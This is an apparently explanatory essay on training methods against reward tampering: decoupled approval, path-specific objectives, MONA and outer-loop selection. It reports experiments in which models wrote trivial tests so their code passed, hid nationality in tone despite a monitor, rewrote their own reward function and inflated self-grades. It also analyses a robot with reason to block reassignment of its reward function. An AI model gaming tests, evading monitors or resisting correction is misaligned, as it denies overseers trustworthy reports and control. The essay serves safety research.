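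REALab is also a fairly easy test. Agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. The blocks can shift all the feedback by a constant but can't raise it only for particular actions, which is close to the kind of corruption that decoupling cancels.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

The supervisor has to rate actions that the learner didn't take. In REALab, a network could rate these actions as easily as any others. A person would have to imagine what each action would have led to, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge may be harder than judging an actual result.

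The ratings must also reflect long-term value, since the learner never looks beyond the current step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests imperfect ratings with MONA, a related method that uses far-sighted approval without decoupling. The agent moves boxes in a small grid and can block a camera to score twice. In the original experiment, ordinary RL exploited this in 91.5% of cases, while perfect approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent never exploited it but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained the agent for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may reflect too little training rather than poor ratings.

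The most fragile assumption is that corruption doesn't depend on the judged action. Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise the ratings of that action in particular. They call such actions self-aggrandizing. Suppose pressing the button persuades the supervisor that pressing is worth 10, but leaves the rating of working at 1. If the learner presses with probability p, the average rating of pressing is 10p, and the average update becomes

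p(1 − p)(10p − 1).

At p = 0.5 the update is +1, so the learner presses more despite the decoupling. Below p = 0.1 the update is negative and pressing dies out. This supports the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at the start.

### Language models

With a language model, the judged action is often text that the supervisor has to read, so a misleading answer can mislead the supervisor even if no user ever sees it. Sampling a separate answer for the user doesn't prevent this.

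Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that feedback can also go wrong when nobody misleads the judge. They studied preference training, in which a judge ranks a model's responses and further training favours the kind that ranked higher. They first trained a model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Further training nevertheless raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

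Decoupling wouldn't prevent this because the word is part of the judged response. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the model, so the result shows how training can amplify such a link but doesn't measure how often one arises.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested another way of protecting the reward. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered questions and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward depended only on a separate measure of accuracy. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades.

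This removes the model's influence on the reward altogether, but it requires a trustworthy external measure. Decoupled approval wouldn't help with a model that chooses its own grade, because the grade would be part of the judged action.

A model can also tamper because of what it learned elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which language models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some then rewrote their own reward function, although no task had trained them to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, and according to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally. Decoupling limits what the current updates reinforce, but it can't prevent a model from having learned to tamper beforehand.

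Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when those grades don't affect the reward, to influence deployment or which data is used in later training. An outer loop that scores later performance could reward this kind of influence.

### Adding an outer loop

Uesato and colleagues mention optimizers that work on several timescales as a complication but don't analyse them. The following is an unpublished inference from the formulas.

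Consider population-based training that ranks learners by the ratings they receive. With the original button, a learner that presses with probability p has a true average rating of 1 − p. But the button adds 10p, so the learner receives

1 − p + 10p = 1 + 9p.

The outer loop therefore copies the learners that press most, even though each inner update makes them press less on average. As in the game against one's own past, the outcome would depend on the population size and the interval between selections.

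An outer loop that measures true approval would rank learners by 1 − p, so it would favour working. These measurements may be expensive, but the outer loop needs far fewer of them than the inner loop does.

Even a secure measure leaves some incentive to influence training if the outer loop credits actions for how well the learner performs after an update. With the original button, the next update averages −0.25 whichever action the learner takes, so pressing adds only noise. If pressing instead multiplied every rating by 10, the next update would average −2.5 after the learner pressed and −0.25 after it worked, so pressing would move the learner ten times as far towards working.

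Decoupled approval gives the learner no credit for this. But an outer loop that multiplied the chosen action's score by the true approval earned after the update would reinforce pressing, because pressing speeds up learning. The learner would then tamper with its feedback to improve its own training, even though the supervisor disapproves of pressing and the outer score is uncorrupted.

Designers who select learners by their ratings could combine decoupling with the idea behind context swapping. The supervisor would rate one learner's proposed actions in a copy of the world where another learner acts. If the acting learner presses with probability q, the judged learner receives an average rating of 1 − p + 10q, so pressing more no longer raises its own score. Like context swapping, this protection fails if selection has given both learners the same weights.

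## Path-specific objectives and myopic optimization

Decoupled approval breaks only the link between an action and the corruption of its own rating. A more general approach is to diagram all the ways an action can affect the reward, then decide which of them to credit in training.

### Drawing an incentive

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, others for its utility (the reward it maximizes), and the rest for other facts about the world. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

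A diagram of a recommender might have four nodes: today's article, today's clicks, the reader's preferences tomorrow, and tomorrow's clicks. Arrows run from the article to today's clicks and to the preferences, and from the preferences to tomorrow's clicks. If both days' clicks count as utility, the recommender can gain by changing the reader's preferences.

An agent that acts optimally has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its expected utility would change when that variable took the value it would have had under a different action, with the agent's actual action held fixed. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a theorem that, for a single decision, a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Whether the incentive exists in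 a particular case depends on the probabilities and utilities.

### Crediting some paths and not others

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt study "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. One example is a reader's political beliefs, which it may be unethical for a company to rank. Another is the price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate. The aim is to remove the agent's incentive to influence such things without having to specify which values they should take.

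The method relies on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. The ordinary effect of an action is the difference between what follows it and what would have followed some default action. A path-specific effect counts only the action's influence along chosen arrows in a causal diagram, and treats the other arrows as though the agent had taken the default action.

Let Z be the delicate variable, a the agent's action and ā the default. Writing Z(a) for the value that Z takes after action a, the two objectives are

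ordinary: U(a, Z(a))

path-specific: U(a, Z(ā)).

Suppose the recommender can show a balanced article or an inflammatory one. The inflammatory article gets fewer clicks today but narrows the reader's tastes, which makes tomorrow's clicks easier to win. The default is the balanced article, which leaves tastes as they are. These are the expected clicks:

| | Today | Tomorrow, actual tastes | Tomorrow, natural tastes | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
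|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Inflammatory** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The ordinary objective favours the inflammatory article, and the path-specific one favours the balanced article.

In an example from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but the short way is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. A path-specific agent marks the person's position as delicate and holds it at its current value when computing the objective. The short way then counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way.

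If the person falls in for some other reason, the present value changes and the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. The objective gives the agent no credit for the push, but it doesn't stop the agent from benefiting from it afterwards.

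### Estimating what would have happened

To use the method, a designer must estimate Z(ā), the natural value of the delicate variable. The paper suggests simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the variable usually changes, or holding it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, because such dependence would restore the arrow the designer wants to remove.

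Experiments alone can't measure these effects over more than one step. Suppose the article affects how often a reader visits, and visits affect both clicks and tastes. The objective combines the visits that follow the actual article with the tastes that would have followed the default one. No reader can be observed under both articles, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed population-based training to score each recommender as if readers' interests had kept their natural values.

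Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating those values slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts on average. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping seemed to work better at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

### Having no incentive and doing no harm

Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. Every article raises interest in its topic, so an accurate recommender changes readers' interests by repeatedly showing them the same topics, even if it has no incentive to change them.

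The same can happen in the example with two articles. If the inflammatory article got 0.7 clicks today, its path-specific score would be 1.3, compared with 1.2 for the balanced one. The recommender would show the inflammatory article to get today's clicks, and the reader's tastes would still narrow.

Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability. The method offers no protection if the article that most interests a reader is also radicalizing.

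### Parameters and reward models as nodes

Training can go into the diagram too. Take two episodes with an update between them, and draw nodes for the first parameters, the first episode's behaviour, the second parameters, the state of the world and the second return. If a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) learns from the first episode and scores the second, it gets a node as well. Arrows then lead from the first episode to the second return through several nodes, and designers can withhold credit for each of them:

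| Arrow | How to withhold credit | What still happens |
|---|---|---|
| **First parameters → second parameters** | Put a stop-gradient on the update | The update still starts from the first parameters |
| **First behaviour → second parameters** | Leave the second return out of the first episode's credit | The behaviour still becomes training data |
| **First behaviour → world** | Leave the second return out of the first episode's credit | The world still carries the change forward |
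| **First behaviour → reward model** | Score the second episode with the present reward model | The reward model still learns from the behaviour |

A stop-gradient removes only the arrow between the two sets of parameters, and only from the derivative. All four arrows remain in the world.

Leaving out the second return discards every effect on it, including any the designer wants to credit. A path-specific objective could be more selective, although this use is an inference from the definitions. Suppose an assistant should get credit for leaving tidy notes for the next episode but not for steering its own training. The designer could run the second episode in the world the first one left behind, but with parameters trained on a default policy's data. The second return would then depend on the notes but not on parameter updates caused by the assistant's behaviour.

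In the game against one's own past, the derivative over two rounds depends on which variable the designer marks as delicate. If the designer marks only the later parameters, the derivative stays at +1/2 and the agent learns to cooperate. If the designer marks the stored last action, the derivative falls to −1/2.

### Ignoring changes to the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), proposes agents that evaluate future states with their current reward function, even if that function has changed by then. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective that holds the reward function at its present value.

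Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for a clean floor tomorrow, but could rewire its reward function so that even a dirty floor earns 10. An ordinary agent would rewire it. An agent that evaluates tomorrow's floor with today's reward function would clean instead, because it expects a dirty floor to earn 0.

However, a reward function also affects how the robot behaves later. Suppose the designers plan to reassign the robot to washing dishes, and it can block the change at a cost of 0.1. Today's function values only clean floors, so the robot's choice depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour:

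| Assumption | Value of allowing the change | Value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| **It will follow the new function** | 0 | 0.9 |
| **It will follow today's function** | 1 | 0.9 |

A robot that correctly predicts its reassignment has a reason to resist it. The designer can remove that reason only by holding the function fixed both when scoring the future and when predicting the robot's later actions. The robot then plans on the false assumption that its function won't change, and may buy floor polish it will never use. It also has no incentive to protect the function from accidental damage.

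The same reasoning applies to a model that plans across its own updates. Such a model has an incentive to interfere with training if it judges future outcomes by its current goals and expects training to change those goals. The incentive disappears if the model plans as though training will leave it unchanged.

### MONA

MONA, the method that Heath tested with imperfect approval, cuts off the future instead of replacing part of it with natural values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

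rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. No later reward enters the update for that action. In the diagram, arrows lead from the action to its immediate result, reward and approval, but no path to the utility runs through later states or rewards. The agent therefore has no control incentive over them, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

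MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that earn a high return through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for writing the tests when its code later passed them. After about 500 training steps, the model trained this way wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. Across ten runs, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests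 but higher on separate, more thorough ones. The researchers had told the model to program badly, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.

The second setting involved loan applications. The model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. Deciding by whether income exceeded expenses was correct 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while deciding by nationality was always correct. The model trained with MONA stayed near an average of 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that by describing the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on nationality. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't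 change.

A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but with either method the average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality in its tone. The penalty therefore did not cause the model to hide the information.

The third setting was the grid with boxes and a camera that Heath later reused. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but with noisier approval it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even an agent that began by always blocking the camera unlearned this under MONA, so the method changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

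Another experiment, in which two models bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### The price of foresight

The protection depends on the overseer judging a plan before seeing its results. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through its tone. Each update still covered a single step, but the approval now depended on the later outcome.

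A more capable forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would score, traders might notice the hidden signal and bid accordingly. The overseer would then reward the trick without anyone having pointed it out.

Approval based only on what people can foresee limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory, MONA loses no performance if the approval equals the true long-term value under the best policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval comes from that expert's policy, but real overseers don't guarantee either condition. The researchers developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend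 it for the systems of 2025, because they expected developers to detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

In Heath's test of learned approval, the agent avoided the exploit but usually failed at the task. The overseer consisted of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting exploitation, and the approval was the difference between their outputs. Heath asks whether MONA prevented the exploitation or whether the approval was too weak to train any coherent behaviour. Most configurations were run only once, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

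### Whether approval brings long-term aims back

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. A useful agent needs a supervisor who approves of actions because they lead to valuable outcomes. Money, access and influence help with almost any task, so an accurate supervisor will often approve of acquiring them. Training will then reinforce this behavior, even though each update covers a single step. If the approval equals the true long-term value, the best policy is the same as under ordinary training. Even with myopic training, the agent may have to reason about the distant future to predict what the supervisor will approve.

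Defenders of myopic training accept this last point but argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. An optimizer that searches over whole sequences of actions will find the one that best exploits an error in the reward. Under approval, each step has to look good to the supervisor. A supervisor who sees an assistant copying its users' passwords to finish a task sooner can disapprove, however well the task goes. Ngo replies that a supervisor who notices this could equally well lower the reward, and that a series of steps could still gradually mislead a supervisor who approves each one.

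The MONA experiments count against the first part of that answer. Both methods received the same feedback, which didn't penalize the trivial tests or the coded tone, yet only ordinary reinforcement learning produced them. But the language models had two steps and no opportunity to gain power, so the experiments don't test whether approval would encourage them to seek it. Much depends on whether the overseer, perhaps with help from other AI systems, stays more capable than the agent. An overseer who can't judge a step in advance will be tempted to wait for the results, and in the loan task the hack returned when approval was based on results.

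### What the designer must know

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Path-specific objective** | Which variables are delicate, how they connect to the rest, and their natural values | Harmful side effects |
| **Ignoring changes to the reward function** | A present reward function that scores future states well | Accidental damage to the function, poor plans |
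| **MONA** | The long-term value of each step, and a step size too small for serious harm | Hacks within one step, missed opportunities |

Some of this knowledge involves moral judgement. The diagram of the news site doesn't determine whether readers' loyalty is delicate, and a designer who doesn't mark it as delicate leaves the recommender free to increase it by any means.

### Selecting on real outcomes

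An outer loop can restore a path that the inner objective removed. Suppose two recommenders have both trained on the path-specific objective, but one still shows inflammatory articles because its training is incomplete. If the outer loop counts actual clicks, the inflammatory recommender scores 1.4 and the other scores 1.2, so the outer loop copies the inflammatory one. Under path-specific scoring, the inflammatory recommender's score falls to 1.1 and the outer loop copies the other one instead. It therefore matters that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied their method to the score used by population-based training.

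With MONA, an outer loop might instead choose the optimization horizon. In the grid task, each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, with at most 50 steps. Blocking the camera and scoring twice therefore earns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. A designer who tuned the horizon for the highest observed reward would pick one long enough for the agent to learn the exploit, even if every agent trained with a shorter horizon behaved well. Tuning the overseer for observed reward carries the same risk, because it favours approval that leads to higher reward, whether or not anyone understands why.

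A more reliable measure of outcomes solves only some of these problems. In the programming task, an outer loop that used the separate tests would favour MONA, because the trivial tests led to bad code. But narrower tastes really produce more clicks, so an accurate count would still favour the recommender that narrows them. To avoid this, the designer would have to estimate how many clicks each recommender would have received if it had left its readers' tastes alone, which a news site can't observe.
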